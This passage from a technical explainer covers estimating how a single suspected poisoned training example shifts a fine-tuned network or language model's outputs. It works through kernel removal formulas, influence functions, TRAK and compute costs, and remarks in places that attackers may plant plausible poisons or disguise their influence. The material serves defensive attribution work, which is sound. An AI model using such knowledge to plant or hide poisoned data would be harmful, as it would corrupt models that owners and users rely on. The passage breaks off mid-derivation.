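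Since X₂ contains X₁, the matrix k(X₂, X₁) consists of columns of K₂. Multiplying them by K₂⁻¹ gives columns of the identity matrix, which pick the entries for X₁ out of k(x, X₂). The two terms in the square brackets are therefore equal, and the difference is zero. The same argument applies to each later dataset.

The proof requires squared error, training to convergence and datasets that only grow. It does not cover removing an example, because the second dataset would then no longer contain the first.

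In each cycle of the experiments, the team recalculated the kernel from the current weights. The theorem motivates this step but does not justify it for finite networks.

### The experiments

Mohamadi and colleagues used four image datasets. In each cycle they scored a random subset of the unlabelled pool and obtained labels for the highest-scoring images.

| Dataset | Labels at the start | Candidates scored per cycle | Labels added per cycle |
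|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 4,000 | 20 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of object and animal) | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The experiments used two kinds of residual network, WideResNets with one or two blocks and a maximum width of 640, and the deeper ResNet18. The team trained them with squared error because it allows the closed formula. In a separate comparison, cross-entropy gave higher accuracy at first, but squared error soon caught up.

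On SVHN, the kernel method produced more accurate models than all its competitors throughout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it matched or beat the best of them, which included entropy sampling and BADGE, a method that selects examples that are both uncertain and varied. The differences were small, at most about three percentage points from random selection. The results are averages over six random seeds.

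### Faster than retraining, and better at selection

To measure the speed-up, the team also ran the selection on MNIST by brute force, retraining the network for 15 passes over the data for every candidate. The kernel method was more than 100 times faster. *NTKCPL* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2023) gives rounded times for the same experiment of three hours per cycle by brute force and three minutes with the kernel method, which would make the kernel method about 60 times faster.

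The kernel method saves time by training the network once per cycle instead of once per candidate. With L labelled examples, U candidates, P weights and E passes over the data, brute force takes time proportional to LUPE. The kernel method takes time proportional to LUP + L²P, so its advantage grows with the number of passes when there are more candidates than labelled examples. Entropy sampling is faster still, taking time proportional to UP.

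Models trained on the images chosen by the kernel method were also significantly more accurate than those trained on the images chosen by brute-force retraining. This is odd if brute-force retraining gives the true values that the formula is meant to predict. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that 15 passes may not train the network to convergence, and that a proper look-ahead might need to average several runs with different settings. The formula may have selected better images partly because it contains no noise from a short training run.

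Accuracy after selection is a poor measure of how well the formula predicts retraining, because a method that predicted the brute-force outputs exactly would have chosen the same images as brute force and ended up with the less accurate model. The brute-force runs computed retrained outputs for thousands of candidates, which could have been used to check the formula's predictions one by one, but the paper reports only accuracies and running times.

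### Which approximation selected best?

On MNIST, the team used the same selection score with four ways of predicting the retrained model: the empirical kernel, the infinite-width kernel, a single gradient step and a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that can be updated exactly. Only the empirical kernel beat random selection.

A Friedman test, which checks whether several methods perform equally well, gave p = 0.0045. Paired t-tests then compared the methods two at a time:

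| Pair | p-value |
|---|---|
| Empirical kernel and one gradient step | 0.0109 |
| Empirical kernel and infinite-width kernel | 0.0093 |
| Empirical kernel and Gaussian process | 0.0014 |
| One gradient step and infinite-width kernel | 0.6863 |
| One gradient step and Gaussian process | 0.0422 |
| Infinite-width kernel and Gaussian process | 0.0742 |

With six comparisons, a few low p-values could arise by chance. After Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, the three comparisons that involve the empirical kernel remain significant, while the difference between one gradient step and the Gaussian process does not. The evidence that the empirical kernel selects examples better is therefore fairly strong, but it comes from one easy dataset.

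The ranking may not carry over to other selection methods. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that its method selected somewhat worse data with the empirical kernel than with the theoretical one. The method selects data without training the network, so it cannot benefit from a kernel that reflects what the network has learned.

Mohamadi and colleagues also varied the maximum width of the MNIST network from 192 to 1,920. At every width, the kernel method beat random selection until the accuracies converged. This suggests that selection doesn't need an extremely wide network, but it doesn't show whether the predicted outputs were accurate at any of the widths. Choosing 20 images out of 4,000 requires only a roughly correct ranking. Each score also sums over thousands of pool images, so a badly wrong prediction on one of them would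 barely change the score, whereas the owner of a poisoned model may care only about that one prediction.

### Adding labels without retraining

In another MNIST experiment, the team added each new label to the kernel model as soon as it arrived. Each addition required one extra row and column in the kernel matrix but no network training. The updated model then helped choose the next image. Accuracy passed 94% after one cycle and reached 96% by the third, about where ordinary batch selection levelled off.

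This experiment is closer to the poisoning problem than the others because the updates used true labels, some of which must have differed from the model's predictions. It shows that the updated linear model was useful for choosing further images, but the team trained the real network on the whole batch at the end of each cycle, so the result does not isolate the effect of any single label.

### A test on pretrained features

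Wen and colleagues tested the same look-ahead score in a different setting, where they trained an image network on unlabelled pictures, froze it, and trained only a small classifier on top. On CIFAR-10 with 80 labels, selecting examples by this score gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for random selection, averaged over five runs. This gap is about as large as the variation between runs. The look-ahead score led by 0.3 points with 500 labels and trailed by 0.6 points with 1,000.

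They had frozen the network partly because the tangent kernel did not predict the whole network well when training started from pretrained weights. They blamed the strong features the network had already learned and its starting weights, which the theory requires to be random. The kernel worked better when applied to the small classifier alone. On CIFAR-100, its estimate of the classifier's accuracy was close to the true accuracy in most cases.

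That check is closer to testing the predictions, though it still concerns a total over many images. The poor result for the whole network matters more here, because the owner of a language model would normally start from pretrained weights too. Wen and colleagues did not resolve how to approximate full fine-tuning.

### An update compared with retraining

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations*, compared a fast update with retraining. Their method uses a Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about the weights of the network's last layer as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the trained values. A formula gives how far each new label shifts that centre.

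This update is closely related to linearised retraining. The gradient of a class score with respect to the last layer's weights is simply the vector of features h(x) that enters that layer. In the version used for several classes, the distribution's covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \Big(I+\sum_i h(x_i)\,h(x_i)^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

and h(x)ᵀΣh(x′) equals the conditional kernel of the last layer with a ridge of 1. For one new example, the class scores on a query x therefore change by

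$$\gamma\,\frac{s_1(x,x')}{s_1(x',x')+1}\,\big(y'-p(x')\big),$$

where p(x′) is the model's vector of class probabilities and γ is an adjustable step size. With γ = 1 this has the same form as the ridge formula for one new example, except that the residual uses probabilities.

The team tested the update on three image datasets and three text datasets, using a pretrained vision model and the language model BERT. They trained each network on a small dataset, applied the update for some new examples, and compared the updated network's accuracy with that of a network retrained on all the data. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

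With 50 initial examples and up to 10 new ones, the update with γ = 1 was too weak to come close to retraining on either of the two datasets tested. The update needed γ = 10 to get close, and γ = 30 made accuracy worse on CIFAR-10. The γ = 1 update, which matches the ridge formula, therefore predicted too small a change, at least by this measure. One likely reason is that a ridge of 1 is much stronger than the weight penalty of 0.0001 used in training. Another is that the update takes a single step, whereas training with cross-entropy keeps raising the score of the correct class. An owner who uses a ridge would have to match it to the real training run, or the estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

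The update improved accuracy on all six datasets with γ fixed at 10. A plain gradient step helped when the initial dataset had fewer than 50 examples, but later it became less effective and sometimes reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 initial examples, the gradient step was about 1,700 times faster than retraining, and the full update had a similar speed-up.

Equal accuracy is still weak evidence that two networks make the same individual predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them. The updated and retrained networks could have been equally accurate but differed on the one query an owner cares about.

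### Look-ahead selection since 2025

Newer methods have moved away from predicting the effect of single examples. In *BoSS*, Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) retrain only the last layer, and only for whole batches of candidates. They use the true labels to show how good selection could be. They argue that retraining with one extra example has little influence on a deep network's predictions. If that holds for a typical example, run-to-run noise could easily hide the effect of a single suspected poisoned example.

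*Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) still scores candidates individually, using influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one example received slightly more weight in training. For a broad family of statistical models, the score is the product of two factors, so it is zero when either is zero. The first measures how well the resulting change in the model's parameters serves the user's goal, and the second is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average.

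Yao and colleagues estimate the unknown label with a separate group of networks, each trained on a different part of the data, instead of relying on the model's own guess. The residual can then be large where the main model is confidently wrong. Including the residual in the score let them reach a target accuracy with substantially fewer labels. But the estimated labels are still the group's best guesses at the truth, and an attacker has no reason to choose a plausible label.

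### Why a poison is a harder case

A candidate usually has a small residual if it is given the label the model scores highest. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture scores of 0.98 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. With the label "cat", the residual has length 0.03. If an attacker labels the picture "truck", the residual has length 1.40, about 50 times as large.

The formula handles this by multiplying both the predicted shift and the distance the weights must move by 50, but the real network may not change in proportion. The largest term that a linear approximation leaves out usually grows with the square of the distance, so it would become about 2,500 times as large. An error of 1% of the original predicted shift could therefore become an error of 50% of the new one.

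The contrast is smaller for images the model is undecided about. With scores of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the residual has length 0.71 if the label is "cat" or "dog" and 1.22 if it is "truck", less than twice as large. A larger residual raises the selection score, so selection tends to favour these images. The experiments therefore included some fairly large residuals, but they provide the least evidence about cases where the model is confident and the label is clearly wrong, as often happens with a mislabelled poison.

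The effects of some poisons should be easier to predict. An attacker can plant text to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, or alter an image but keep its correct label. The residual can then be small, and the active learning setting is a closer match. But if the residual and the predicted weight displacement are far larger than for ordinary training examples, the success of look-ahead selection gives little reason to trust the estimate.

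## What changes when the suspect example is already in the deployed model?

The update formula adds an example to a model that was not trained on it. Usually, though, the owner of a poisoned model has a deployed model that was already fine-tuned on the suspect example along with the rest of the data.

### Further training does not remove an example

The owner could try warm retraining, which means deleting the suspect example and continuing to train the deployed model on the remaining data. If the model fits all its data exactly, this leaves the weights unchanged, because each remaining example moves them in proportion to its residual, and all the residuals are zero.

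In the three-weight model from the worked example, training on the two clean examples and suspect A ends at the weights (−1, 1, 2). The third weight is 2 only because of the suspect. These weights also fit both clean examples, so warm retraining, which continues from them on the clean examples alone, leaves them unchanged, and the output on the query (1, 0, 0.5) stays at 0. Cold retraining starts again from the original starting weights, ends at (−1, 1, 0) and gives an output of −1. The suspect's effect on this query is therefore 1, but warm retraining would estimate it as 0.

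The theorem that warm and cold retraining agree in infinitely wide networks is no help here, because it covers only datasets that grow.

A penalty on distance from the starting weights eventually makes the two agree, because only one set of weights then minimises the linearised model's loss. This can take a long time. With a ridge of 0.1, only the penalty shrinks the third weight, which still has 37% of its value at ηt = 10. Ordinary weight decay would not restore the right model even after long training, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the pretrained checkpoint.

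For a fine-tuned model, the counterfactual the owner needs is therefore cold retraining from the pretrained checkpoint, without the suspect example.

### The removal formula

Let X now contain all the fine-tuning inputs, with the suspect example as number i, and let f₀ be the model at the pretrained checkpoint. With a ridge λ, define

$$G=(K+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad a=G\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The fine-tuned linearised model is f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)a. Each entry of a is the coefficient of one example's gradient in the total weight change.

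Deleting only the suspect's term, aᵢk(x, xᵢ), gives the wrong answer because the clean examples' amounts also depend on the suspect. In the worked example, a = (−3, 1, 2) and the kernel between query and suspect is 1.5, so the deleted term is 2 × 1.5 = 3, but the correct value is 1. The first clean example has an amount of −3 because it cancels the suspect's effect on the first weight. Without the suspect, its amount would be −1.

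A standard identity gives the corrected amounts without inverting a new matrix. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, use it to remove one training example from the tangent kernel model. Removing example i changes the inverse from G to

$$G-\frac{G_{:i}\,G_{i:}}{G_{ii}},$$

where G₍:ᵢ₎ is column i of G and G₍ᵢ:₎ is row i. Multiplying by Y − f₀(X) turns a into a − G₍:ᵢ₎aᵢ/Gᵢᵢ, whose entry i is zero, as it should be. The suspect's contribution to the output on x is therefore

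$$f(x)-f_{-i}(x)=\frac{a_i}{G_{ii}}\,\big[k(x,X)\,G\big]_i .$$

For the three-weight model with no ridge,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\0&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query has k(x, X) = (1, 0, 1.5), so k(x, X)G = (0.5, 0, 0.5). The contribution is (2 / 1) × 0.5 = 1, and removing the suspect undoes the shift that adding it caused.

The first factor, aᵢ/Gᵢᵢ, is the residual that a model trained without the suspect would have on it. The formula gives this residual, which is 2 here, even if the deployed model's own residual is zero. The second factor equals the ratio of conditional kernels in the formula for adding an example. Cold removal and addition therefore have equal and opposite effects within the linearised model. The owner needs only one matrix inverse to calculate the removal effect of every training example.

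Statisticians have used this result for half a century. With a positive ridge, the first factor can also be written as

$$\frac{a_i}{G_{ii}}=\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=1-\lambda G_{ii}.$$

The number hᵢ is the example's leverage, which measures how closely the fitted output at xᵢ follows its own target. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) gives the version for ordinary linear regression and credits it to Miller in 1974. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) credits a version for kernels to Stone, also in 1974. In the straight-line example, the line fitted with the outlier (5, 1.2) misses it by 3.16, and the outlier's leverage is 25/39. Dividing 3.16 by 1 − 25/39 = 14/39 gives 8.8, which matches how far the clean line misses the outlier.

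Zhang and Zhang compared the formula's predictions with real retraining for networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 to 80,000 units, each trained on 5,000 images from two classes. For the 40 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of at least 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.97. These networks suited the theory unusually well because they were extremely wide, only their first layer was trainable, and a penalty kept the weights near their starting values.

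The formula describes a finished training run, but an example's influence can rise and fall during training. Zhang and Zhang flipped 40% of the training labels and used the linearised model to track which images mattered most at each stage. Correctly labelled images had the most influence at first. Mislabelled ones then overtook them, and their influence gradually declined once the model had learned them. If the owner stopped training early, the finite-time solution therefore suits the estimate better than the fully converged one.

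### Which weights to expand around

The removal formula needs gradients at some set of reference weights, and the choice affects which question the estimate answers.

| Reference weights | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | What would fine-tuning have produced without the suspect? | The approximation must hold for the whole fine-tuning run |
| Deployed model | How would the finished model shift if the suspect's remaining pull on the weights disappeared? | The answer is close to zero for a suspect the model already fits |
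| Model retrained without a suspect group | What would adding this suspect to the cleaned data do? | It costs a training run and depends on a good guess at the group |

The pretrained checkpoint matches the owner's question best, and it allows a check that needs no retraining. The owner can use the linearised model to predict the deployed model's output on the query, with the suspect included, and compare the prediction with the real output. If the two differ greatly, the owner should put little trust in the prediction without the suspect. Agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence, because errors that cancel with the suspect included might not cancel without it. The checkpoint is also free of the suspect's influence only if the suspect was in the fine-tuning data and not the pretraining data.

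Expanding around the deployed model keeps the approximation close to the weights the owner cares about. But, as with warm retraining, if the model fits its data exactly, then Y minus its outputs is zero, so a is zero and every example appears to have no effect.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a widely used attribution method, also expands around the final weights. It treats the expanded classifier as a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Under cross-entropy, the residual is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The residual never reaches zero, but for a memorised example with p = 0.999 it is only 0.001.

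TRAK partly avoids this problem by averaging the residual 1 − p over models trained on random subsets of the data, some of which exclude the example. If p is 0.999 for the half of the models trained on the example and 0.2 for the other half, the average residual is 0.40.

The third option is to remove everything suspicious, retrain once and expand around the cleaned model. The owner can then use the formula for adding an example, with a residual measured on a real model instead of one reconstructed by algebra. Comparing the deployed and cleaned models also gives the combined effect of the group, apart from run-to-run noise. But each suspect's estimate is for the effect of adding it alone. If the group contains near-duplicates, that can be far larger than the effect of removing it from the full dataset.

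### Duplicates and groups

When a dataset contains near-duplicates, adding up the estimates for removing each one does not give their joint effect. Suppose the attacker planted suspect A twice and the owner uses a ridge of 0.1. Together the two copies shift the output on the query (1, 0, 0.5) by 0.99. Removing only one changes the output by 0.04, so the two single estimates add up to 0.08, about a twelfth of the joint effect.

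The removal formula extends to a group S:

$$f(x)-f_{-S}(x)=\big[k(x,X)\,G\big]_S\,\big(G_{SS}\big)^{-1}a_S .$$

Here G₍SS₎ is the block of G for the group's members. Multiplying its inverse by a₍S₎ gives the residuals that a model trained without the group would have on its members. For the two copies, both residuals are 1.91. The single-example formula gives 0.16 for each, because it assumes the other copy is still in the training data.

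*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) develops a related method for removing large groups of examples. The method solves for the new amounts of the remaining examples, so the problem gets smaller as more examples are removed. When Sun and Valaee removed between 10% and 90% of the 2,000 images used to train linearised networks, the estimated weights stayed close to those from retraining the same linearised networks. This confirms that the algebra works for large groups but does not test whether the linearised model predicts an ordinary network.

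An owner should group examples that can stand in for each other. Similar wording is a useful clue, but a more direct measure is the conditional kernel between two suspects, calculated with all the suspects left out of the clean data and scaled by their own values:

$$\frac{s(x_i,x_j)}{\sqrt{s(x_i,x_i)\,s(x_j,x_j)}}.$$

A value near 1 means the two examples change the model in almost the same direction, so if their targets also agree, they belong in one group. Examples from the same source or with the same odd phrase are worth grouping too, even if this value is low. If the group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects, then removing any one member probably had little effect because the others produced the same behaviour.

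Results for a larger group can be harder to interpret, because removing many ordinary examples can also change an answer. The owner should therefore compare the suspect group with random groups of the same size. The approximation also gets worse as the group grows. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in experiments on image classifiers, the error from linearisation rose sharply as more of the training data was removed.

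Park and colleagues train TRAK's models on random subsets partly to deal with duplicates. This works for small groups. If an example has two copies, a random half of the data leaves out both about a quarter of the time, which reveals their joint effect. If it has ten, a random half leaves them all out only about once in 1,000 subsets, and it practically never leaves out all of 250 poisoned documents.

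### How influence functions relate to the formula

The best-known way to estimate the effect of removal is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into machine learning in 2017. It measures how the trained model responds when one example's weight in the loss falls slightly, and then extends that rate of change until the weight reaches zero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss (the Hessian) and L the suspect's own loss. The estimated weights without the suspect are

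$$\theta_{-i}\approx\theta+H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta).$$

In a neural network, H may have no inverse. The Gauss-Newton approximation avoids this by keeping only the curvature that a linearised network would have, and a small damping term λ guarantees that the inverse exists. For squared error, H becomes JᵀJ + λI, where the rows of J are the training gradients. The estimated contribution to the output on a query is then

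$$\big[k(x,X)\,G\big]_i\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big),$$

with the kernel calculated at the deployed weights. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses the same link to study which materials influence a network's predictions about other materials.

If the kernel and ridge are the same, the influence function differs from the removal formula only in not dividing the residual by 1 − hᵢ, which can make its estimate much too small. For suspect A with a ridge of 0.1, the leverage hᵢ is about 0.92 and the trained model's residual is 0.16. The influence function estimates an effect of 0.08 on the query (1, 0, 0.5), but removing A changes the output by 0.95.

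The influence function fails here because the suspect's effect is far from linear in its weight in the loss. Halving that weight reduces the effect only from 0.95 to 0.87, and at a tenth of the original weight the effect is still 0.54. Most of the change happens close to zero weight, but the influence function measures the slope at full weight.

Zhang and Zhang show that this problem gets worse as the ridge λ gets smaller. If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the influence function misses at least μ/(μ + λ) of the change in output. In the three-weight example, this bound is 79% and the actual shortfall is 92%. Their theorem concerns test loss, so it includes an additional term that is usually small. They also found larger relative errors for training examples in sparse regions of the data, and a planted example that resembles little else in the dataset could easily be in such a region.

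One correction is to leave the suspect out of H as well. For squared error, this makes the estimate exact in the linearised model. Sun and Valaee use this version and say the full H is an acceptable substitute when the removed share of the data is small. But a suspect whose gradient has little in common with the others can have leverage close to 1, however large the dataset.

For logistic regression, Park and colleagues start from a formula with a similar correction:

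$$\frac{g(x)^{\top}M^{-1}g(x_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,g(x_i)^{\top}M^{-1}g(x_i)}\,(1-p_i),\qquad M=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,g(x_j)\,g(x_j)^{\top}.$$

*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* drops the denominator from its estimator because including it had little effect on the results. The paper's main test averages over thousands of examples and over random halves of the training data, so an error on a single unusual example would hardly change the score.

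### Why influence functions disagree with retraining

Earlier studies had found that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network. To find out why, Bae and colleagues went from cold retraining to the influence function in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs. They did this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per network, removing one at a time.

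The table gives the average distance between outputs on the training data before and after each step. The scale of the outputs varies between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Source of disagreement | What changes at this step | Small network, FashionMNIST | Autoencoder, MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training starts from the trained weights | 2.97 | 20.74 | 4.43 | 57.93 |
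| Proximity gap | A penalty discourages moving away from them | 0.39 | 14.33 | 4.06 | 30.76 |
| Non-convergence gap | The model's own predictions replace the training targets | 0.41 | 11.41 | 4.94 | 61.68 |
| Linearisation error | A linear expansion replaces the network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Solver error | A fast method solves the equations approximately | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 3.32 |

The first three steps account for most of the disagreement in every network. For logistic regression with a weight penalty, which has only one best solution, all five numbers were zero to three decimal places.

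Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps, not errors, because each one changes the question. After those three steps, training minimises what they call the proximal Bregman objective. With θ_d for the deployed weights and N for the number of training examples, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_j D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta),\,f(x_j;\theta_d)\big)-\frac1N L(z_i;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_d\|^2 .$$

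The first term penalises changes to the deployed model's predictions on its training data; for squared error, each D is half the squared change. The second rewards a higher loss on the suspect example, and the third keeps the weights close to their deployed values. The solution is a model that fits the suspect example's target less closely but otherwise differs as little as possible from the deployed model.

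Influence functions predict this solution well. For five networks trained on MNIST digits, the predicted changes in test loss correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the changes under this objective, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for cold retraining and −0.28 to 0.51 for warm retraining. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on twenty removals, but the difference is large and appears in all five networks.

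Bae and colleagues argue that this modified question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. But it is a poor substitute when the owner needs to know the size of a poison's effect. If the deployed model fits the suspect exactly, the suspect's term in the first sum cancels the curved part of its loss in the second, leaving only a linear term proportional to the suspect's residual, which is zero. The objective then leaves the model unchanged, however much the suspect altered it during training.

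The small linearisation errors do not show that linearised retraining is accurate either. Bae and colleagues measured them for small changes to the trained weights, with a penalty on larger ones, whereas an expansion around the pretrained checkpoint has to stay accurate throughout fine-tuning. The transformer, which had only two layers, also had by far the largest linearisation error in the table.

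The non-convergence gap arises because the model has not finished learning. To reduce it, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and compared the results. This cancels most of the change caused by training for longer. On four datasets, the rank correlation with influence estimates was between −0.14 and 0.57 for ordinary warm retraining and between 0.52 and 0.75 for the paired runs. A model's owner can do the same, but both runs start from the deployed weights, so the comparison can still miss what the model has already learned from the example.

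### What researchers have found since

Later work on language models has largely accepted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats its estimates as approximating the modified objective, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) does the same.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another justification for influence functions. They prove, under some assumptions, that after long enough training influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a small change in an example's weight through every step of a training run. This holds even if the loss has many minima, so the method depends less on the unrealistic assumption of a single best solution. But both methods still measure the effect of a small change in weight, so they can miss most of the effect of completely removing a high-leverage example.

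Other work has examined how sensitive the kernel version is to errors in the kernel. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, prove that if the kernel matrix is wrong by at most ε, with ε smaller than the ridge λ, then G is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda(\lambda-\varepsilon)}.$$

With a ridge of 0.1 and a kernel error of 0.01, the error in G is at most 1.1, while G itself can be no larger than 10. If the kernel error is 0.09, the limit on the error in G rises to 90, which is too large to be useful. Kernel drift during fine-tuning is one source of such errors, so a very small ridge is risky even when it matches the one used in training.

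Minoza and colleagues also studied a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from parts of the input. They calculate that a network using this attention on MNIST would need a width of more than 10²⁴ to behave like its infinite-width limit. When they made small adversarial changes to the training images, the most influential examples switched between helpful and harmful two to nine times as often as in a standard network. An attacker might therefore be able to disguise an example's influence. This evidence is indirect for language models because the simplified attention operates across the whole training set and the width calculation assumes random starting weights.

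Sun and Valaee suggest that removal estimates may suit fine-tuned models, whose weights often stay near the pretrained checkpoint, but they did not test any. In their experiments with an ordinary network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, a stronger penalty on distance from the starting weights made the estimates match retraining more closely. The stronger penalty also made the network less accurate on new images.

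## How is the estimate computed for a large language model?

The removal formula compares weight gradients, each with one entry per model weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the gradients of 10,000 fine-tuning examples would take up about 140 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients or approximate the matrix that the formula inverts, which introduces different errors depending on the method.

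### The computation, step by step

The owner first chooses what to measure, usually the log-probability of one fixed reply, as in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Measuring a broader behaviour requires an average over many replies. To find the training text behind toxic output, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, averaged the gradients of many toxic replies and subtracted the average gradient of harmless ones, because common words and punctuation otherwise received high scores. The result is still a single vector. The owner of a poisoned model could likewise subtract the gradient of an ordinary reply from that of the planted reply.

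The next step is to compute the gradients of the training examples. Each takes one forward and one backward pass through the model at the reference weights, so the total computation is similar to one pass of fine-tuning over the data. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring 1 billion tokens with a 1-billion-weight Llama model takes 145 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, 10,000 examples of 500 tokens would take a 7-billion-weight model about four hours. They reduced the 145 hours to 7.5, partly by computing the scores on a model with 160 million weights. The small model was good enough to find toxic text, but its gradients can't be used to measure how much the deployed model's answers changed.

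In the third step, TRAK compresses each gradient into a short list φ of k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. With k = 4,096 and four bytes per number, the lists for 10,000 examples take up about 164 megabytes. The random matrix would fill 57 terabytes, so a program has to generate it piece by piece.

What remains is a small linear system. Let the rows of Φ be the compressed training gradients, including the suspect's. The owner solves

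$$\big(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I\big)\,v=\varphi(x')$$

and can then score any number of queries. For squared error and a single output, the suspect's estimated contribution to the output on x is

$$\frac{\varphi(x)\cdot v}{1-\varphi(x')\cdot v}\,\big(y'-f(x')\big).$$

This is the earlier removal formula with compressed gradients. The number φ(x′)·v is the suspect's leverage, and f is the linearised model fitted to all the data.

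The table gives approximate costs for examples and queries of 500 tokens, using the common rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Step | Arithmetic operations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one query | 2 × 10¹³ | 14 GB before compression |
| Gradients of 10,000 training examples | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 140 TB if kept whole |
| Random projection of those gradients | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 164 MB |
| Building and solving the linear system | 4 × 10¹¹ | 67 MB |
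| Scoring one compressed query | 8 × 10³ | 16 KB |

The projection takes more arithmetic than the gradients, which is why Park and colleagues wrote a specially optimised program for it.

The best order of the steps depends on the number of suspects and queries. With one suspect and many queries, the owner solves once for the suspect and reuses v. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* searches many training texts for the sources of a few replies, so it solves once per query and compares the result with each training gradient as it is computed, without storing the training gradients. To keep hundreds of queries in memory, it replaces each layer's query gradient with a rank-32 approximation, which barely changed the scores.

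### What random projection loses

A random projection roughly preserves the inner product of two gradients. With k = 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 1/√k, or about 1.6%, of the product of the gradients' lengths. This error hardly matters when the gradients are similar, but it can be larger than the true inner product when they are nearly perpendicular.

Projection distorts the conditional kernel more, because this kernel depends on the part of the suspect gradient that the clean gradients cannot reproduce. If the n clean gradients are linearly independent, projecting to k numbers reduces s(x′, x′) on average to a fraction 1 − n/k of its original value, or 76% with 1,000 clean examples. The numerator s(x, x′) shrinks by the same factor on average, so the ratio becomes noisier but stays roughly right until n comes close to k.

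With 10,000 such examples and k = 4,096, the compressed clean gradients can reproduce any suspect gradient exactly. The conditional kernel is therefore zero, and the formula works only with a ridge. Some of the result may come from the compression. A simple check is to double k and see whether the estimate changes.

### One output in place of a whole vocabulary

At each position in a text, a language model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. The full kernel for two positions is therefore a table with a row and a column for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of positions.

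The single-output approximation from the active learning experiments replaces this table with one number, calculated from one score or from the scaled sum of them all. Mohamadi and colleagues explain why this can work by splitting the kernel in two. If the last layer multiplies the features h(x) by a matrix W, then

$$K(x,x') = \big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,I \;+\; W\,K_h(x,x')\,W^{\top},$$

where K_h is the tangent kernel of the features. The first part treats all tokens alike and does not link different tokens. The second part does link them, but the links are weak in a wide network if the rows of W are random and independent. For fully connected networks of width n at their random starting weights, the team proved that the relative error of the approximation is of order 1/√n.

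A trained language model has no such guarantee. Related words tend to have similar rows in W, so an example that makes "Monday" more likely may also make "Tuesday" more likely. The single-output kernel omits this link. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) notes that the approximation has remained effective in experiments around pretrained weights.

Tomihari (2026) uses the same split in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. Features from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The first part of the kernel therefore does little to distinguish one query from another. Most of the difference between queries comes from the second part, where the single-output approximation is least accurate, so the estimate calls for caution.

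Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that the sum of scores suits trained networks better than a single score. This may not hold for language models, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the sum therefore describes a shift that, by itself, would not affect the model's answers.

### Why cross-entropy has no closed solution

With squared error, the residuals of a linearised model change in proportion to the weights. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero therefore gives linear equations, which can be solved with a matrix inverse. With cross-entropy, the residual is the target minus a probability that depends on the weights through exponentials, so the equations are no longer linear.

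Even a model with one weight shows the problem. Let its output be w, let the correct class have probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and train on one example with a ridge of 0.1. The best weight satisfies

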